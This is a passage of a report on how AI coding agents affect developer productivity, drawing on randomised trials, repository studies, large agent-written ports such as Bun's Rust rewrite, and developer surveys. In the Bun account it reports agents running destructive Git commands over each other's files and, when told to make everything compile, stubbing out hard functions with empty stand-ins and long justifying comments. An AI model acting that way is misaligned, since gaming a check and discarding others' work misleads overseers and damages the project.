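The benchmarks described so far leave out the person who writes the request, waits for the agent and reads the result. An agent can solve a task quickly and still slow its user down if the instructions take a long time to write or the patch takes a long time to check. To measure the overall effect, researchers have run trials that randomly assign which developers use AI, or which tasks they use it on, and have compared project records from before and after developers started using agents.

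### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

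One of the issues concerned a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted every extra exclamation mark as another sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to be fixed without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes. Each issue could be fixed only once, with or without AI, so the trial compared averages over 246 issues.

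Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Because the developers chose the issues before the random assignment, they couldn't improve the result by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on issues they knew well, which suggests that experts on a mature project had the least to gain. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to firmly establish such explanations, and that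 AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The tools in this trial are now more than a year and a half old, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistaken belief still matters because much of the evidence on newer tools comes from asking people how much time they save.

### Developers who will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include zero effect.

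METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI.

Suppose a developer has ten issues. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth issue from a trial, the trial will correctly find that AI made no difference to the other nine. Randomisation gives a fair comparison only for the tasks that developers submit.

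Other problems probably pushed the estimates in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to report how long a task took when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to do some tasks without AI. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

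Other designs for such a trial have their own drawbacks. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but they would no longer be doing their own work.

### Faster work, weaker understanding

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot on a fixed task, with both running GPT-4.1. The agent edited the user's files, while the chatbot gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The 54 participants, all computer science students, had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board.

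They then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, without being able to look at the program. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend the game, for example by adding a reset button, and everyone used the chatbot for this part.

The agent group finished the game sooner and met more of its requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about how well they understood the code, a large gap for a study of this kind. The agent group did only slightly better at extending the game, even though it started from better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

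That last comparison is weaker than the others. Participants were assigned the agent at random, but the quality of their first programs could also depend on their skill, so a chatbot user who produced a good program may have been a better programmer than an agent user who produced an equally good one.

In the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming wrote better first programs. In the agent group, prior knowledge made little difference to the quality of the program, though it still predicted how well students understood what they had produced. A working program was therefore poor evidence that the student understood it. This matters for how teams ensure correctness, because they have usually been able to assume that at least one person understood each change.

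The participants were students working on one small new program with an older model. A professional who maintains a program for months has more time and more reason to learn how it works. But *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier controlled study of regular users of AI assistants, had a similar result. Participants needed less effort with an agent and could complete tasks they might not have managed otherwise, but they did not always understand what the agent was doing.

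There is less evidence on whether the next developer has more trouble with the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment that found no added difficulty with code that people had written with AI help. This is compatible with the benchmark results on agents' own code, because a person working with the AI may remove mistakes that an agent alone would leave in.

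### Projects that adopted Cursor

Trials last hours or weeks, but badly organised code may take months to cause trouble. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without one.

He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. If code complexity rises by 50% in projects that adopt a tool and by 10% in similar projects that don't, the tool's estimated effect is roughly 40 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found no sign of diverging trends before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

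In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, they added an average of 29% more lines, and the number of commits (saved batches of changes) barely changed. Warnings from automatic code analysis rose by 30% and total code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

Larger programs naturally have more warnings and complexity. Once He and colleagues accounted for size and other changes over time, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. That increase is much smaller than the headline figure, but it fits the laboratory finding that agents tend to concentrate complexity in large functions.

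He and colleagues also found that projects with more complexity and more warnings grew more slowly afterwards. But they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's initial benefit, so the 42% rise can't explain why the gain vanished so quickly. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In line with this, the gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration.

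A configuration file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not how much anyone used it. The comparison projects may also have been using other AI tools. The study therefore estimates what visibly adopting Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time, not the difference between working with and without AI. Most of these projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and few would have had the formal review that a company might require.

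### Do reviewers stop looking?

Review is often the last check before an agent's code goes into use. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. The merge rate doesn't measure how carefully they read the changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for signs that reviewers become careless with practice. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. As reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, they approved a larger share and scrutinized them less. However, all four agents in the data received updates during 2025. If their code improved, it could have been sensible to approve more of it with less inspection.

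*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used AIDev to study 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity as a comparison group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in the comparison group, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

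That is good evidence against blaming the arrival of agents in a particular repository. It's weaker evidence against AI as a cause in general, because developers can use an agent privately and submit the result under their own names. If reviewers everywhere were seeing more AI-written code, standards could have slipped in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Awan did find other changes that the comparison group didn't share. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. Coding effort stayed about the same, so developers didn't seem to be doing less work. The longer descriptions may be weak evidence about the developers, since an agent can write a long description as easily as a short one. Additional tests are more useful, provided they check the intended behaviour.

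Reviewers can also become more careful when they know that code is AI-generated. *AIDev* (2026), the paper about the dataset, cites experiments in which developers with this knowledge searched and checked more, but found the work more mentally demanding. Such careful review may be hard to keep up as the amount of code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reached the conclusion in its title after following the same developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code.

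### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) claim that AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of released software. They combined GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people had access to agents. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed from their own earlier averages.

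These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work under the developer's supervision, while autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request. The last column counts only work that agents submitted themselves.

| Activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
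| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Adding the columns gives the paper's headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The commit total includes autonomous agents, but the release total doesn't, because these agents can't publish releases themselves. Their pull requests could still contribute to releases that people publish. Comparing interactive agents alone is fairer, and the gap is still big, with 109% more commits and 20% more releases.

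The percentages are also averages across people, so they don't measure growth in the total amount of code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

The sample also changes between rows. The release estimate includes only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 people, compared with 17,346 in the commit estimate. If the release sample has more established developers, who tend to gain less, part of the drop from commits to releases would come from comparing different people. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern at different levels of activity, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

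People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To check, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. Paying for a GitHub Pro subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits showed a lasting rise of 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. Even if that whole rise were due to busy periods, it would account for only about a fifth of the 109% rise with interactive agents.

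The release estimates are less certain. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were 1% and close to zero, respectively. Releases also vary in how much software they contain. A team that releases monthly makes twelve releases a year whether each contains five improvements or fifty, and a website can change every day without a formal release. The number of releases rose much less than the amount of coding, but this does not establish that users received little extra software.

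App stores provide a partial check. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. That increase is much larger than the 30% rise in GitHub releases. The number of new Android apps grew more slowly, and growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

However, each month's new apps attracted no more total use in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. In the app stores, at least, the gap between software published and software used is clearer than the gap between code written and software published.

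The figures may have changed. Dubey (2026), in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code*, quotes what appears to be a later version of the paper's abstract, which reports more than 500,000 developers, 240% more commits and 80% more projects.

### Is human work the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of development combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage produces *G* times as much as before and the human work stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

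(*θG*^ρ + 1 − *θ*)^(1/ρ)

Here *θ* is how strongly output responds to a small increase in input from the previous stage, and *ρ* depends on how easily extra input can replace human work. The values *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3 best fit the autocomplete results, which means extra code is a poor substitute for the work of reviewing and combining it.

Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines by 3.28. Applying the formula once predicts 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. After five steps it predicts 9% more releases, compared with the measured 10%. If *G* were infinite at the first stage, so that writing code took no effort, the formula would predict only 20% more pull requests and 9.5% more releases. This is similar to Brooks's argument that speeding up one part of the work can't help much if the other parts stay the same.

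Interactive agents exceeded both limits, with 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. If the model is roughly right, writing code faster can't explain these gains by itself, so the agents must also help with later stages, for instance by finding the files that belong together or preparing changes for review.

The model has two adjustable values and was fitted to five results from a single tool, so its predictions are only rough. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the hours people spent on review, and the monthly release schedule described above would produce a similar pattern without a shortage of reviewers. The evidence is consistent with review and integration becoming scarcer than coding, but establishing this would require measuring how people spend their hours.

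### Why the measurements disagree

In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, but they took 19% longer to complete the issues. Counting only the lines in the repository would have made them look more productive with AI.

Working on several tasks at once can produce a similar conflict between results that are all correct. Suppose a developer used to make 20 changes in a 40-hour week, at two hours each. With agents, each change takes 2.4 hours from start to finish but needs only 1.2 hours of the developer's attention, so the developer can run two at a time and make 33 changes a week. A trial that timed each change from start to finish would find a 20% slowdown, while repository data would show 67% more changes. The developer would report spending 40% less time on each change. If the team publishes once a month, the number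 of releases wouldn't change.

He et al. found that the gain in activity soon faded, while Demirer et al. found one that lasted at least 30 weeks. One reason may be that the first study followed projects and the second followed people. If a developer uses an agent to start a new project, that work adds to the developer's output but not to the old project's. The studies also used different comparison groups. He et al. used projects from the same period, which may have had other AI tools, while Demirer et al. used an earlier year, when agents were rarer. Many developers in the second study also had access to newer models. Among early Claude Code adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

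Agents also change which tasks people attempt. If a developer builds a small tool that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand, repository data will include it, but a trial that times work on existing issues won't. The developer may value the tool highly even if it has only one user and never appears in a release.

Different measures can't explain everything, though. METR asked the developers in its first trial about completion time itself, and their average estimate of a 20% saving was well outside the range the data supported. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this as a sign that it took less time.

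## Reports on large projects written mostly by agents

The developers in METR's trials worked on one issue at a time. In 2026 several engineers gave agents whole programs to write, some close to a million lines long, and published accounts of how it went. The accounts describe what the engineers did while agents wrote the code, and how they decided that the code worked. They aren't experiments, since nobody built the same program both with and without agents.

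### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases memory a program no longer needs, and Bun had many bugs in which it released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and rewriting it in Rust would have occupied three engineers full time for about a year.

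Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes porting it in 11 days that May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work went roughly like this:

1. **Guide.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to decide when the program should release its memory, and recorded the answers in a table. Other agents reviewed both files, and Sumner read them too.
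2. **Trial.** Agents translated three of the 1,448 Zig files, to test the process before paying for the rest.
3. **Translation.** For each remaining file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of this code worked yet.
4. **Compilation.** The harness ran the compiler on one part of the program at a time and saved the error messages, about 16,000 in all. Agents divided up the list and fixed them.
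5. **Tests.** Once the program could start, agents worked through the failing test files until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The agents shared their work through files and Git. Within two minutes of the full translation starting, one agent had run `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, and another had run `git reset --hard`, which discards them. Because the agents were all working in the same folder, they were disturbing each other's files. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid any Git command except committing a specific file, then split the work among four copies of the repository with 16 agents in each.

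The reviewing agents received only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would close it a moment later. Rust would have freed the same memory at the end of the block, so the library would have used it after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

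Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, and usually fixed problems by changing the process that generated the code instead of editing the code by hand. For example, when the task was to make everything compile, agents began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

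Before merging, Sumner checked that the tests were running and compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. On Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, even though 92% of the input tokens came from the cache.

### What got past the tests

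By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that used to work but no longer did), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One line of Zig used `assert` to check the result of adding a file to a list. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function call, so the program always adds the file. The agents translated it to Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with the code inside the brackets. The feature worked in debug builds but broke in the release build that people used, because that build never added the file.

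Another regression came from a placeholder. The Zig code stored long filenames in blocks of at least 2,048 entries. An agent wrote 64 instead, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but none did. This lowered the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. Huntley's agents had also left placeholders a year earlier.

The low limit also exposed an older mistake in the Zig code, which could write one position past the end of a list. The agents had copied this error into the Rust version. The Zig version had been compiled without a check for it on macOS and Linux, whereas Rust stopped the program. Comparing a port with the original helps find differences, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

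Two reviewing agents also missed all these faults. They ran the same model as the agents that wrote the code, and Iyengar found that language-model judges tend to miss the same errors, so more reviewers of the same kind might not have helped much.

The new version fixes 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version and is 2% to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks. Bundling the same project 2,000 times in one process used to take 6,745 MB of memory and now takes 609 MB. Some of these improvements came from work the team did after the port. Still, the team had tried to fix that memory leak in Zig and had not been confident enough to merge the change.

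Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) the day after Sumner's account appeared. He recalled that Sumner had joined the Zig community as an eager beginner who moved fast, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering", though Kelley thought this was a healthy way to learn. If the original code reflected that way of working, a careful rewrite in any language might have removed some of the bugs. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the bugs either, and says that other Zig projects don't have these problems.

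The new code quickly went into wide use through Claude Code, which has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says that barely anyone noticed, and Willison (2026) confirmed on 19 July that an installed copy of Claude Code contained it. The translation took 11 days, but 66 days after the merge the Rust version of Bun itself was still available only as a preview. In those 66 days, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began automatically testing every parser with random input.

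Checking may not explain the whole delay. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for part of this period.

### GitHub's runtime, one component at a time

GitHub's Copilot agents run on a harness called the Copilot runtime, which GitHub moved from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, did most of the port by directing agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he estimates that before agents this would have taken a whole team a year or two.

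Sumner had translated all of Bun at once to avoid writing temporary code that connected the old and new parts. Toub instead ported the Copilot runtime in stages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes 128 pull requests, with connecting code that let the Rust and TypeScript parts call each other. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the mixture throughout. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that GitHub published 135 releases during the port. Users therefore tried new parts while others were still being ported, and when something broke, the latest replacement was an obvious place to look.

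Toub also avoided the Git conflicts that Sumner ran into. He explained that every agent session had its own branch and its own copy of the files (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). For the part of the runtime that coordinates sessions, one agent session started 15 others, each working separately.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the changes and built the connections to other programming languages. Engineer's Codex reports that the project took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, but does not count the teammates' time.

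Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. One person would have had to read about 11,000 lines every working day. The average pull request would have contained more than 6,000 lines of new Rust, so even a careful reviewer had to rely heavily on the tests. GitHub accepted and released the program although nobody had read all of it, which meets the first section's criterion of a change in how people ensure correctness.

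In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when it ran as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program. Running it inside another program was still optional in October.

### A C compiler from an empty folder

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch, whereas the Bun and GitHub agents translated code that already worked. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that Carlini's agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three types of processor. The agents had no internet access, though the training data for their model, Claude Opus 4.6, presumably included the source code of other compilers.

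Carlini used an outer loop much like Huntley's, with one copy for each agent. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file named after it into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. After working on its task, each agent merged its changes with the other agents', deleted its file and ended its session. The next agent could read progress files in the repository to see what had been tried.

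This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because every agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one huge test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the cause. Because the selections differed, the agents could work on different bugs at the same time.

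Most of Carlini's own work went into tests and feedback of this kind. The tests had to print very little, because long output would fill the agents' context windows. They also needed a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of the cases, since agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

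The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites it was tried on, but it has serious gaps. It still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage is over 60 KB and the limit is 32 KB. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program that can run, are still unreliable. The programs it produces are slower than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations are all turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits and mostly failed, because fixes kept breaking something else. SWE-Milestone measured the same problem in agents that had to build on their own earlier work.

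Chris Lattner, who has designed several widely used compilers and languages, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and long-term maintenance matter more when agents automate implementation. He also expects agents to take over much of the translating and rewriting of programs that people now do by hand.

### Products with nothing to compare against

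A new product has no earlier version and usually no outside tests. In a February 2026 account of what it called harness engineering, OpenAI described how a team that began with three engineers had Codex write all the code for a new internal product over five months. The repository grew to about a million lines, including documentation and tools. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and this rate rose as the team grew to seven.

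Pull requests averaged nearly 700 lines, so each engineer would have had more than 2,000 lines a day to read, on top of deciding what to build next. The main evidence that the product works is that hundreds of people at OpenAI have used it, some of them every day. This is weaker evidence than a test suite, because people who work alongside the developers can report problems directly and may put up with faults that paying customers wouldn't accept.

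GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026) describes a smaller project that added 28,858 lines to a new research tool in under three days. The developer got the best results by explaining assumptions at length and planning with the agent before it changed anything. According to the report, agents do well on tasks with a clear scope but need a lot of guidance on harder ones.

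| Project | Size | Time | Cost of AI | Human part | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | About 780,000 lines of Rust | 11 days to merge | $165,000 | One engineer directing agents; a team afterwards | Existing test suite, original Zig code |
| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | One engineer, with teammates for review and connections | Existing end-to-end tests, gradual release |
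| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher writing tests and harness | Public test suites, GCC |
| OpenAI's product | About a million lines in total | 5 months | – | Three engineers, later seven | Checks made for the project, internal users |

For the three projects with a known cost, the AI bill comes to between 15 and 21 cents per line of finished code. That excludes the engineers' time and the earlier work of creating the tests and software used to check the code. Bun's developers had spent years writing its tests, and other people had written GCC and the compiler test suites.

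### How far success depends on an existing check

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program acts as a specification. A new product has none, so its builders still face Brooks's problem of working out the requirements. That may be why ports are so common among the large projects people have described.

The quality of the check also matters because, as the theory section showed, it limits what retrying can achieve. A suite that makes over a million comparisons should accept few wrong results. Carlini wrote from experience that the check has to be "nearly perfect" because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

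OpenAI's product is the best evidence that a large project can succeed without an existing check, since a small team used agents to build a large, usable program and created the checks along the way. But the standard for success was weaker than Bun's. Sumner could say that the new program passed every test the old one had passed, while OpenAI's team could say only that its product did what they currently wanted and that people used it.

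A good reference program isn't enough, either. Scott Chacon set out to have agents write Grit, a new version of Git in Rust, with Git itself as the reference. Chacon expected to write an instruction file, run a group of agents in loops and finish in a few days, but found that it "does not work that way". The agents writing the C compiler had GCC as a reference and still couldn't write the missing stage needed to start Linux.

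GCC, the reference compiler in Carlini's project, was available from the start, but the agents remained stuck on compiling Linux until Carlini thought of mixing its output with their own compiler's. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against the Rust version unchanged. If Sumner had written them in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden a mistake in the program.

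The successful ports also all had someone who knew the original code well enough to recognise a bad translation. Sumner, for example, had written the original Bun. Microsoft once advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and the Bun port went faster than that, not counting the work after the merge. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. The Bun port provides little evidence about the old systems that governments and banks most want to replace, because those often have few tests and their authors may have left long ago.

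Sumner also gave up some of Rust's benefits so that people could still understand the code. The agents kept the structure of the Zig program almost line for line, and the team planned to make it more like ordinary Rust later. About 4% of the new code is in sections that switch off some of Rust's safety checks. A team that treated its code like compiler output would have no reason to give up those benefits to keep the code familiar. On the first of this report's three tests, then, Sumner mainly wrote guides and prompts during the port but expected people to read and edit the program afterwards.

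### Who wrote the accounts

Most of these builders work for companies that sell the agents they used. Anthropic owns Bun and employs both Sumner and Carlini. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and OpenAI sells Codex. The builders also chose which projects to describe, and an engineer whose agents produced unusable code has little reason to publish a long account of it.

Carlini's account is more credible because he lists so many of the compiler's faults and admits he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified. Sumner's list of regressions can be checked against public code. The estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand are much less reliable. As Sumner says, nobody would have done the Bun port by hand, so the alternative to the 11-day port was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs. Toub similarly says agents made this type of project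 feasible. The main gain may therefore be in projects that would once have taken too much work to start, a gain that the trials of existing issues couldn't measure.

Some ambitious projects get more publicity than later scrutiny. Willison (2026) compared Carlini's compiler to FastRender, a web browser that the company Cursor had agents build in January 2026. A browser isn't quite a new product in the sense used above, since the web has published standards and public tests. A browser can display some pages in a demonstration and still be far from reliable, just as a compiler that builds Linux can be a poor replacement for GCC.

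Reports that count every attempt are rarer and more useful. Microsoft began using GitHub's coding agent in May 2025 on the main repository of .NET, a software platform with millions of lines of code that its maintainers review closely. Of the agent's 878 pull requests, maintainers merged 535, closed 253 without merging, and had not yet decided on 90. They therefore rejected about a third of those they decided on. Some of the rejected changes may have been experiments that nobody meant to keep, and the earliest came from models that are now old. But .NET has extensive tests and expert reviewers, as the successful ports did, and a reader who saw only the 535 merged changes would get a very different idea of how well the agent had done.

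## Surveys and practitioners' accounts: how the work is said to have changed

The engineers in the previous section were a small, unusually skilled group, and most worked for companies that sell agents. Surveys cover far more developers and can show how many of them use agents, how much they trust the agents, and which decisions they want to keep making themselves. But surveys record opinions, and METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

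### Who uses agents, and who answers surveys

The largest recent survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the respondents who use AI, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). They mostly use AI to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

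Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Including less frequent users, the share was 59%, almost double the 2025 total. Daily use was more common among senior executives (50%) and software architects (52%) than among developers (40%).

DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its 2025 report. It found that 90% used AI, up from 76% in 2024 (TechTarget, 2025). That figure covers AI of any kind, including chatbots, so it doesn't conflict with Stack Overflow's 59% for agents. The survey preceded the November 2025 release of Claude Opus 4.5, which made agents reliable enough for many more developers to adopt.

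None of these samples is random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Many developers now visit less often because they ask an AI instead, which could make the survey understate the use of agents. A survey about AI may have the opposite bias. *State of Web Dev AI survey*, from beSpacific, describes one with 7,258 respondents, whose organisers warn that developers who already use AI were probably more likely to answer.

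Comparisons between years are even weaker because Stack Overflow changed its survey. Until 2025 it asked about AI use "in your development process", but in 2026 it asked about use in a respondent's "role at work", which could include writing emails. It also stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers.

### What counts as trust

In 2026 Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools and agents, and 14,304 people answered:

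| Answer, shortened | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% to 87% in a year. The new answer options probably explain much of that rise. A developer who reads every line an agent writes can choose the first answer, but might have reported distrust if asked to choose between trusting and distrusting AI. The table is better evidence that trust depends on checking than that trust has risen, and it shows that fewer than 7% of respondents trust AI with important decisions.

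DORA's respondents were similarly cautious in 2025. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 24% trusted AI a lot or a great deal and 30% a little or not at all, while more than 80% said it had made them more productive. These answers are compatible, because a tool can save time on many tasks even if its user has to check everything it produces.

### Time saved and time spent checking

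The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). AI probably didn't become less useful. Perhaps developers who now use AI for everything no longer remember clearly how long the work took without it, or Atlassian surveyed a different mix of people. Either would make the fall a poor measure of how agents have changed.

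Estimates of hours saved have a deeper problem when people use agents for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), only one of 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. For the other 43, there may be no slower version of the work to compare with.

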